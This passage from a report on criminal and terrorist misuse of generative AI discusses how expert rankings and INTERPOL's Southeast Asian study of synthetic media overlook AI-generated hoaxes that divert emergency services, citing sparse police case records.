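Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, considered seven kinds of harm that terrorists might do with generative AI and, in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025), identified radicalisation by chatbots as the most difficult problem. Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’* reported his view that the threat remained theoretical without more evidence of use.

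Older rankings didn't treat diversion as a separate problem. In 2020, researchers at University College London asked experts to rank 20 ways that criminals might use AI. They rated impersonation with fake audio or video among the most worrying, but the list had no entry for diverting emergency services. A 2021 United Nations report sorted terrorist uses into cyberattacks, physical attacks and political interference, and a diversion hoax could fall under any of them. *Not My Voice!* (2024), a classification of harms from speech generators, includes the Torswats swatting service only as one line in a table of incidents.

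INTERPOL's study of synthetic media in Southeast Asia, part of its Project SynthWave, is the most detailed police assessment of the technology. It names false identities for fraud, sexual deepfakes, disinformation and malware as the four main threats, and doesn't discuss the diversion of emergency services. The researchers used interviews and questionnaires to find the threats police met most often, so a rare threat would be unlikely to appear.

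Few of the region's police forces could have supplied a count anyway. Over the past year, Laos had recorded no synthetic media cases, Cambodia three, and the Philippines seven among 10,004 cybercrime cases, although Philippine police regard the threat as serious. INTERPOL says this gap exists partly because police have no separate category for AI offences and file them under the resulting harm, such as identity theft. It adds that victims may not realise a fake was involved and officers may not know how to register the complaint. If a force recorded a synthetic hoax as a false alarm and the burglary it drew police away from as an ordinary burglary, it would have no record of the diversion to give INTERPOL. INTERPOL's follow-up project, *Project SynthWave PLUS*, runs until February 2027.
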